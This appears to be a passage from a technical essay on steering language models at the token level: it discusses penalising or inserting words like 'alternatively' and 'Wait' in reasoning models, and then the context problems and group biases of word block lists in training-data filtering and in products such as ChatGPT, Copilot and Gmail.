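A milder penalty can discourage a model from giving up on an idea too early. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models changed approach far more often in wrong answers than in correct ones. That alone doesn't show that switching causes errors, because a model may also switch when a problem is hard. But more than 70% of the wrong answers contained at least one line of thought that could have led to the right answer, according to two other models acting as judges.

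The researchers therefore subtracted 3 from the logits of switching words such as "alternatively" during the first 600 tokens of each line of thought, which divided their odds by 20. They then lifted the penalty until the next line of thought began.

| Model and test | Switching words per answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview, hardest MATH problems | 12.6 → 5.7 | 83.1% → 83.7% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, GPQA | 21.1 → 7.3 | 57.6% → 59.1% |
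| QwQ-32B-Preview, AIME 2024 | 16.1 → 13.9 | 38.3% → 44.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, AIME 2024 | 8.2 → 4.5 | 61.4% → 64.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2024 | 13.8 → 5.7 | 73.8% → 74.8% |

Accuracy rose every time, including for a distilled model. However, the largest gain came with the smallest drop in switching words, so their number can't fully explain the gains. Timing may matter more. *SmartSwitch* (2025) similarly treats switching as useful but criticizes frequent and hasty switches.

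A prompt telling DeepSeek-R1 to complete every idea did less. Switching words fell only to 12.0 per answer, and accuracy fell to 72.4%.

### Forcing the model to write "Wait"

The opposite intervention keeps a model reasoning when it is about to stop. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 examples of reasoning. When the model was about to end its reasoning, the software blocked the token that marks the end and inserted "Wait". In one example, the model counted two r's in "raspberry", then reread the question after the inserted "Wait" and found the third.

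Inserting "wait" repeatedly raised the model's AIME 2024 score from 50.0% to 56.7%, or two more problems out of 30. The gain levelled off at six insertions, and blocking the end of the model's reasoning too often could send it into a loop.

*It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, 2025) found that inserting "Wait" usually doesn't change a model's answer. After one "Wait", four other models repeated their previous answer between 70% and 99% of the time on AIME 2024. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B stayed at 77.8% after one insertion and after two. Changes could also make an answer worse. Asked whether 9.11 or 9.8 is larger, one model corrected its mistake after the first "Wait" and went back to the wrong answer after the second.

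*Budget Internalization* (2026) later reported a similar result. Up to four insertions made a version of Qwen3.5-4B write about 2,600 more tokens per answer, but its accuracy levelled off.

### Cause or sign

"Wait" has some causal effect on what a model writes next, because each token becomes part of the text the model uses to compute the probabilities for the next token. Muennighoff and colleagues tested this by twice preventing a model from ending its reasoning and comparing the effects of inserting different words at those points.

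| Inserted text | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model stops normally | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| Nothing | 50.0% | 90.2% | 55.1% |
| "Alternatively" | 50.0% | 92.2% | 59.6% |
| "Hmm" | 50.0% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| "Wait" | 53.3% | 93.0% | 59.6% |

Inserting any of the three words worked better than forcing the model to continue without one. Which word the software inserted hardly mattered, since "Wait" led on AIME by only one problem. If these words only marked checks that the model would have made anyway, inserting them should have made no difference.

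But the NoWait transcripts show that a model can check its work without these words, and it can also learn to solve problems without them. Kou and colleagues examined 18 cases in which reinforcement learning began with a model that almost never wrote "wait". Accuracy on MATH problems rose by a median of 42.9 points, and in 17 cases the word remained very rare. Other common openers such as "hmm" and "hold on" didn't replace it. In contrast, 13 of 14 models trained on written reasoning picked up the word. For them, "wait" is at least partly a habit copied from their training texts, which fits the larger losses of distilled models under NoWait.

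The word "wait" can still be a sign that the model has noticed an error. Kou and colleagues put arithmetic errors into some solutions and recorded whether the model soon wrote "wait" or a similar word. For the open model OLMo-3, reinforcement learning made these words a better indicator of whether a step was wrong, but it also made the model more likely to write them in general.

Counting words like "wait" is an unreliable way to measure checking. *Decoupled Physical Modeling and Execution for Physics Reasoning* (2026) counts an answer as reflective if it contains an expression such as "wait", "hold on" or "verify". Under NoWait, an answer that replaced "wait" with "hold on" would still be counted as reflective, while one that just recalculated the result would not.

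## Harm that depends on context

A word list treats a token the same way in every sentence, but whether a text does harm depends on the rest of the sentence, the speaker and the purpose. A list therefore allows harmful text made of unlisted words and blocks harmless text that contains a listed one.

A block list separates harmful from harmless text perfectly only if every harmful text contains at least one listed word and no harmless text contains any. Two sentences about a kitchen fire show that no list of words can always do this:

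- "If the oil in the pan catches fire, pour water on it."
- "If the oil in the pan catches fire, never pour water on it."

Following the advice "If oil catches fire, pour water on it" could cause severe burns, while "If oil catches fire, never pour water on it" is correct advice. Every word in the first sentence also appears in the second, so a list of banned words that blocks the first must also block the second. A list of banned phrases could block only the first by including "fire, pour", but it would miss "fire, throw water on it" and block "Once you have put out the fire, pour yourself some tea".

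Penalties and boosts have the same limitation because they are fixed numbers. After "catches fire," the safer next token is " never", but after "To make the tea," the sensible one is " pour". This violates Cohen and colleagues' condition for an exact fixed list, which is that one token's relative advantage over another must be the same in every context.

### The same word in different sentences

| Listed word | Harmful | Harmless |
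|---|---|---|
| An ethnic slur | A man shouts it at his neighbour | A court report quotes what he shouted |
| "queer" | A stranger shouts it at a couple in the street | A student group uses it in its own name |
| "breast" | A sexual comment about a colleague | "See a doctor if you find a lump in your breast" |
| None | "… pour water on it" | "… never pour water on it" |

A slur has the same meaning in the street and in a court report, but a man in the street uses it as an insult, while the reporter only quotes it. Banning the slur during generation can do real damage when a model is reporting what someone said. Suppose a model is summarising the trial and has written "The defendant called the victim a". In this invented example, it gives the slur a probability of 0.90, " thief" 0.04, " liar" 0.03 and everything else 0.03. Banning the slur multiplies the other probabilities by ten, so " thief"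 rises to 0.40. The summary would then attribute to the defendant a word he never said and hide the evidence of a racist motive.

For quotations, masking the word in the finished text is safer than banning it during generation, because the reader can see that something is missing. In this example, a soft ban would probably leave the slur in place because the alternatives are much less likely. But a hostile rant can make a slur just as likely, so the model's confidence is a poor guide to whether the word does harm.

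Whether "queer" is offensive depends on the speaker as well as the sentence, because many people who were insulted with the word now use it for themselves. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) cites research on a similar case, a reclaimed slur that people consider less offensive when a Black speaker says it than when a white speaker does. A chat model often has no information about who is writing, so even a perfect understanding of the text would not always be enough to tell whether a word is offensive.

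Banning "breast" could change medical advice. If the model's next choices are " neck" and " armpit", the resulting sentence is still true, but it no longer answers someone who asked about breast cancer.

### Weighing the two errors

A hypothetical service produces 10,000 answers, of which 100 are harmful. Sixty of the harmful answers contain a word on the banned list, and so do 198 (2%) of the harmless ones. If the service blocks every answer that contains a listed word, it catches 60 harmful answers and misses 40. It also blocks the 198 harmless answers, so about 77% of the answers it blocks are harmless, even though it blocks only 2% of all harmless answers.

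Adding words to the list reduces the misses and increases the mistaken blocks. One way to decide whether a word belongs on it is to estimate h, the share of its uses that are harmful, and compare the costs of the two errors. If passing a harmful use costs P and blocking a harmless one costs M, listing the word is worthwhile when

h × P > (1 − h) × M

or, equivalently, when h is greater than M / (M + P). If passing a harmful use is nine times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the word should be on the list when more than 10% of its uses are harmful.

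The same list can be right for one service and wrong for another, because both h and the consequences of blocking or allowing a word vary between services. In the chat of a children's game, "breast" may usually be part of a sexual remark, and blocking it does little harm. On a hospital's website, almost every use is harmless, and blocking the word could delay treatment.

The formula also treats all mistaken blocks as equal, whoever they affect. In practice they affect some groups much more than others.

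### Whose writing a word list removes

Dodge and colleagues examined the pages that the developers of C4 had removed from their training data for containing even one word from a banned list. Schick and colleagues later banned the same words in GPT2-XL. The list was originally compiled to keep offensive words out of a search engine's automatic suggestions.

The list removed about 30 million of 395 million pages (8%), but 21% of the tokens. The removed pages therefore averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for the rest. We would expect this even if listed words were spread evenly, because a long page has more chances to contain one.

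Dodge and colleagues sorted a random 100,000 of the deleted pages into 50 groups by topic. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others were about medicine, science, law or politics. Pages outside those 16 groups could still be offensive, so the other 69% may not all have been deleted by mistake.

The word list was more likely to remove pages that mentioned a sexual orientation than pages that mentioned a race or ethnicity. The researchers read a sample of 50 deleted pages and judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be inoffensive or not sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating. The list contains "sex", which may be enough to catch "same-sex".

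They also estimated which variety of English each page was written in.

| Variety of English | Share of pages the list removed | Share of the pages that remained |
|---|---|---|
| African American | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | about 2% |

The program that assigned these labels was trained on 60 million tweets, combined with census data on the places they came from. If it treated some listed words as evidence of African American English, it would have given that label to more of the pages that contained them, so part of the 42% could come from the labelling. Even without the list, African American English would have made up only about 0.11% of C4, so the list is not the main reason it is so rare there.

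Dodge and colleagues recommend against using block lists to build training data. They expect models trained on the filtered text to perform worse on writing by and about minorities, but they did not train a model to test this.

Filtering may reduce a model's general ability too. In *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021) compared two small models, one trained on unfiltered web text and the other on text filtered with a word list. The model trained on filtered text correctly predicted the last word in 46.2% of test passages, compared with 49.0% for the other model. A gap remained even without the test passages that contained listed words, so the loss extended beyond those words.

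*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) tested several filters on web pages from August 2024. Stranisci and Hardmeier looked up the people named on each page in a database that lists their gender and origin, then counted how many mentions each filter would remove along with the surrounding sentence. Their "post-colonial" category covers people from former colonies and minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

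| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list used for C4 | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Hate-speech word list | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Perspective API | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| FastText classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check classifier | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |

Both lists and two of the three classifiers removed women at a higher rate than men of the same origin. For Perspective, the difference was tiny among Western people and absent in the post-colonial group. Some of the removals were deliberate. The most common occupation among the Western women removed was pornographic actor, which was not among the five most common before filtering. A developer who wants to exclude pornography might accept these removals, but they leave fewer mentions of women in the data.

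The most frequent matches show that a match reveals little about context. For the C4 list, they were "dick" (also a man's first name), "sex", "porn", "ass" and "nude". The top five for the hate-speech list included "slave", which any history of slavery contains, and "married to", which appears in many biographies.

Stranisci and Hardmeier counted only people in the database, who are mostly well known, so their percentages may not hold for everyone else. It is also hard to tell how far the findings apply to current models, because the recent reports among the 55 technical reports they surveyed often describe their filters only in general terms or do not mention them.

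Neither study tested banning words during generation, which replaces a word instead of deleting a page. The same groups would probably notice such a ban most. Someone who asks a model to tidy up a message in their own dialect could get it back with the friendly swearing replaced. A gay couple asking about their legal rights could get an answer that avoids the word "sex".

### Lists in products

**Names in ChatGPT.** In late 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer". *ChatGPT refuses to say one specific name* (Cuthbertson, 2024) reported that asking for the name produced the message "I'm unable to produce a response" and ended the chat. Users soon found five more names that had the same effect. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* lists them as Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

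OpenAI told the Guardian, in a statement quoted by ZME Science, that a tool had "mistakenly flagged" the name "David Mayer" and kept it out of responses. OpenAI attributed the block to its internal privacy tools, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Mind Matters. The company soon unblocked the name, but according to The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things*, the other names were still blocked.

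This was probably a filter on text ChatGPT had already produced, because the chat ended in an error. A ban in the next-token distribution would have made the model continue with some other name or description.

OpenAI did not explain each name, but two of the men had publicly complained about false statements. Fortune (2023) reported that ChatGPT had named Hood, an Australian mayor, among those found guilty in a bribery case involving his former employer. His lawyers said he was the one who reported the bribes and that he never faced charges. 404 Media quotes Turley, a law professor, who wrote that ChatGPT had accused him of sexual harassment on a trip that never took place and had cited a newspaper article that didn't exist.

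In both cases, the harm came from the statement, not the name. Blocking "Brian Hood" prevents the false sentence "Brian Hood took bribes", but also the true one "Brian Hood reported the bribes". It would not prevent the same accusation against "the mayor" when the conversation makes clear which mayor is meant. The block reliably kept the full name out, which may have been enough for OpenAI's purpose. Techdirt says a reader noticed the block about a month after Hood threatened to sue, a year and a half before the other blocks became widely known.

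Blocking "David Mayer" creates another problem, because many people have that name. One was a theatre historian who was confused on terrorist watch lists with a member of Islamic State who used the name. Techdirt suggests the historian as a likely reason for the block, though this is speculation. A block requested by one David Mayer would apply to all of them, because a list of names, like the watch lists, doesn't distinguish between people who share a name.

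**Words in GitHub Copilot.** Copilot suggests code to programmers. In 2021, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt of New York University found that it contained a list of 1,170 words. According to NYU's *Banned*, Copilot checked both the programmer's input and its own output against the list. Besides offensive terms, the list included "Israel", "Palestine", "communist", "liberal" and "socialist".

A programmer might need "Israel" for a menu of countries or "liberal" for a table of election results, although these words can also appear in hostile text. A human reviewer could easily have pointed this out, but the software stored the words as hashes, codes computed from each word that hide it from anyone who opens the file. To recover a word, someone has to guess it and check whether the guess gives the same code. Hashing keeps a file of slurs out of plain sight, but it removes one of a list's main advantages,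 which is that people can read it.

**Pronouns in Gmail.** Smart Compose, a Gmail feature that Google launched in May 2018, suggests how to finish a sentence as the user types. KPBS (2018) reports that in January 2018, before the launch, a Google researcher typed "I am meeting an investor next week" and got the suggestion "Do you want to meet him?", although the sentence didn't give the investor's gender.

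Google tried several other fixes before stopping Smart Compose from suggesting any gendered pronoun. The product's managers explained the decision in a Reuters report carried by Global News, and a Google spokesperson confirmed to Mashable that the company had acted before the launch. The ban affected only the suggestions, so users could still type "him" or "her".

The ban also blocked some safe suggestions. After "My brother is in town and I'm going to meet", the pronoun "him" involves no guess about gender. But the change affected less than 1% of suggestions, according to Gmail's product manager, quoted in Government Technology's *Question of the Day for 11282018* (2018). And when Smart Compose has no acceptable suggestion, it can make none, and the user just types a few more characters. A chat assistant has to finish its sentence, so the same ban would push it towards awkward or misleading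 wording.

### Checking whether a listed term fits

Translation software has a similar problem with lists of required terms. A company may want its software to use a particular English term whenever a certain Korean word appears, but many Korean words have several unrelated meanings. Baek, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Accurate Translation via Semantically Appropriate Application of Lexical Constraints*, give the example of a word that can mean "tax system" or "detergent". With "tax system" on the list, their software produced a translation offering customers a gift of a "kitchen tax system".

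To prevent this, they added a module that decides whether a listed term fits the sentence:

1. Someone supplies two example sentences in which the Korean word has the listed meaning.
2. A language model trained on Korean turns the word into a vector in each example and in the new sentence. The vectors depend on the surrounding words.
3. A small classifier compares the three vectors and estimates the probability that the word has the same meaning in all three sentences.
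4. If the module decides that the meaning is the same, the software attaches the English term to the Korean sentence, and the translator usually copies it. Otherwise the translator receives the sentence without the term.

The researchers trained the classifier on 48,836 sets of three sentences, based on a Korean dictionary. They tested it on 600 sentences with words not in its training data. The listed translation was right in half of these sentences. The module was correct in 92.3% of cases, and it improved the translations in the half where the listed term was wrong.

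In the other half, the translator used the correct term 98.06% of the time without the module but only 91.59% with it, because the module sometimes rejected a term that fitted. BLEU, a measure of overall translation quality, fell only from 20.91 to 20.80, a difference that was not statistically significant. If the translator doesn't get the listed term, it can often still find an acceptable one.

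An even split between right and wrong meanings makes the module look more useful than it would be on many real lists. It recognised 92.3% of the wrong meanings and mistakenly rejected 6.7% of the right ones. If a listed Korean word appeared 1,000 times and had a different meaning in only 20 of them, the module would prevent about 18 wrong translations but reject the right term about 66 times. It reduces total errors only when more than about 7% of the uses have a different meaning. It may still be worthwhile below that point, because "kitchen tax system" is a much worse error than a slightly different term for the tax system.

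A block list could use the same design, with example sentences that use a word as an insult. That would help with "ass", which can also mean a donkey. It would probably help less with the court report, because a slur has the same meaning when someone quotes it. Baek and colleagues also had the complete Korean sentence before the translation began, whereas a model generating text has only the words so far. The words "You stupid" may be enough to justify banning "ass" as the next word, but the word that shows a harmless meaning often comes later.

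Self-debiasing does not need example sentences. It penalises words that become more likely after an introduction describing the text that follows as harmful. It, too, can use only the text so far.

### Scoring the whole passage

A classifier that scores a complete passage can use the words before and after a listed word. It can also flag a threat made of ordinary words. The biggest drawback for a chat service is delay, because the service has to hold back the text until the classifier has checked it. If the text fails, the model has to write another version, as it did up to three times in the test by Welbl and colleagues.

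Ngo and colleagues tested a different way of using the whole context, to filter training data. They wrote short statements typical of the views they wanted to exclude, such as a white supremacist slogan. For each web page d and statement t, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters calculated ln p(t | d), the log-probability of the statement as a continuation of the page. If the slogan is a likely continuation, the page probably expresses similar views. The filter removes a page if any statement's log-probability is above a threshold.

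Eleven of the company's staff read a sample of pages and sorted them into categories. "Discussion" means text that explains a sensitive subject or argues against harmful views. In this comparison, the filter flagged the 10% of pages that scored highest.

| | Harmful | Discussion | Other harmless text | Unreadable or not English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged pages | 9.43% | 5.86% | 83.16% | 1.55% |
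| Other pages | 0.66% | 0.80% | 92.66% | 5.88% |

Flagged pages were about 14 times as likely to be harmful as the others, but most were still harmless. Weighting the two rows by number of pages shows that the filter caught about 61% of all harmful pages and 45% of all discussion. It had much the same trouble with context as a word list, because a page that criticises white supremacists also makes their slogans more likely. The researchers finally chose a stricter threshold, which removed only 3.7% of the data.

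Scoring a page of a few hundred tokens with this model takes around a trillion arithmetic operations, while looking up its words in a list takes almost none. Smaller models with 128 and 355 million parameters needed less computation but didn't reliably find the harmful pages.

Classifiers also differ in what they flag as harmful. In the tests by Stranisci and Hardmeier, profanity-check flagged only 36% of the sentences that the FastText classifier had flagged. A classifier that has learned to rely on swear words, as critics say Perspective has, can make the same mistakes as a word list, and its rule is harder to inspect.

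### Combining a list with a classifier

Ngo and colleagues first removed pages with a word list, then filtered the rest by score. They suggest that a narrower list, combined with their filter, could preserve more discussion of sensitive subjects. How well a combination works depends on whether a text has to fail one check or both to be removed.

In the earlier example of 10,000 answers, the list flags 60 of the 100 harmful answers and 2% of the 9,900 harmless ones. A hypothetical classifier flags 80 of the harmful answers and 3% of the harmless ones. We assume for now that the two make errors independently.

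| Rule | Harmful answers stopped | Harmless answers blocked | Answers the classifier must score |
|---|---|---|---|
| List alone | 60 | 198 | 0 |
| Classifier alone | 80 | 297 | 10,000 |
| Block if either flags it | 92 | 489 | 9,742 |
| Block only if both flag it | 48 | 6 | 258 |

Blocking an answer when either the word list or the classifier flags it stops the most harm, but it makes the mistaken blocks of both checks and still requires the classifier to score nearly every answer. Requiring both flags almost eliminates mistaken blocks and takes little computation, because the classifier scores only answers that contain a listed word. However, it lets through every threat made of ordinary words.

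The last row depends heavily on the independence assumption. If the classifier flags every answer that contains a listed word, requiring both flags blocks the same answers as the list alone, including 198 harmless ones.

A service can use different rules for different words. If a court has banned publication of a witness's name, the service can block the name without running the classifier, since it is harmful in almost any sentence. For "breast", the service can wait for the classifier's score before deciding. It can also run the classifier on answers with no listed words when the subject is dangerous enough to justify the extra computation.
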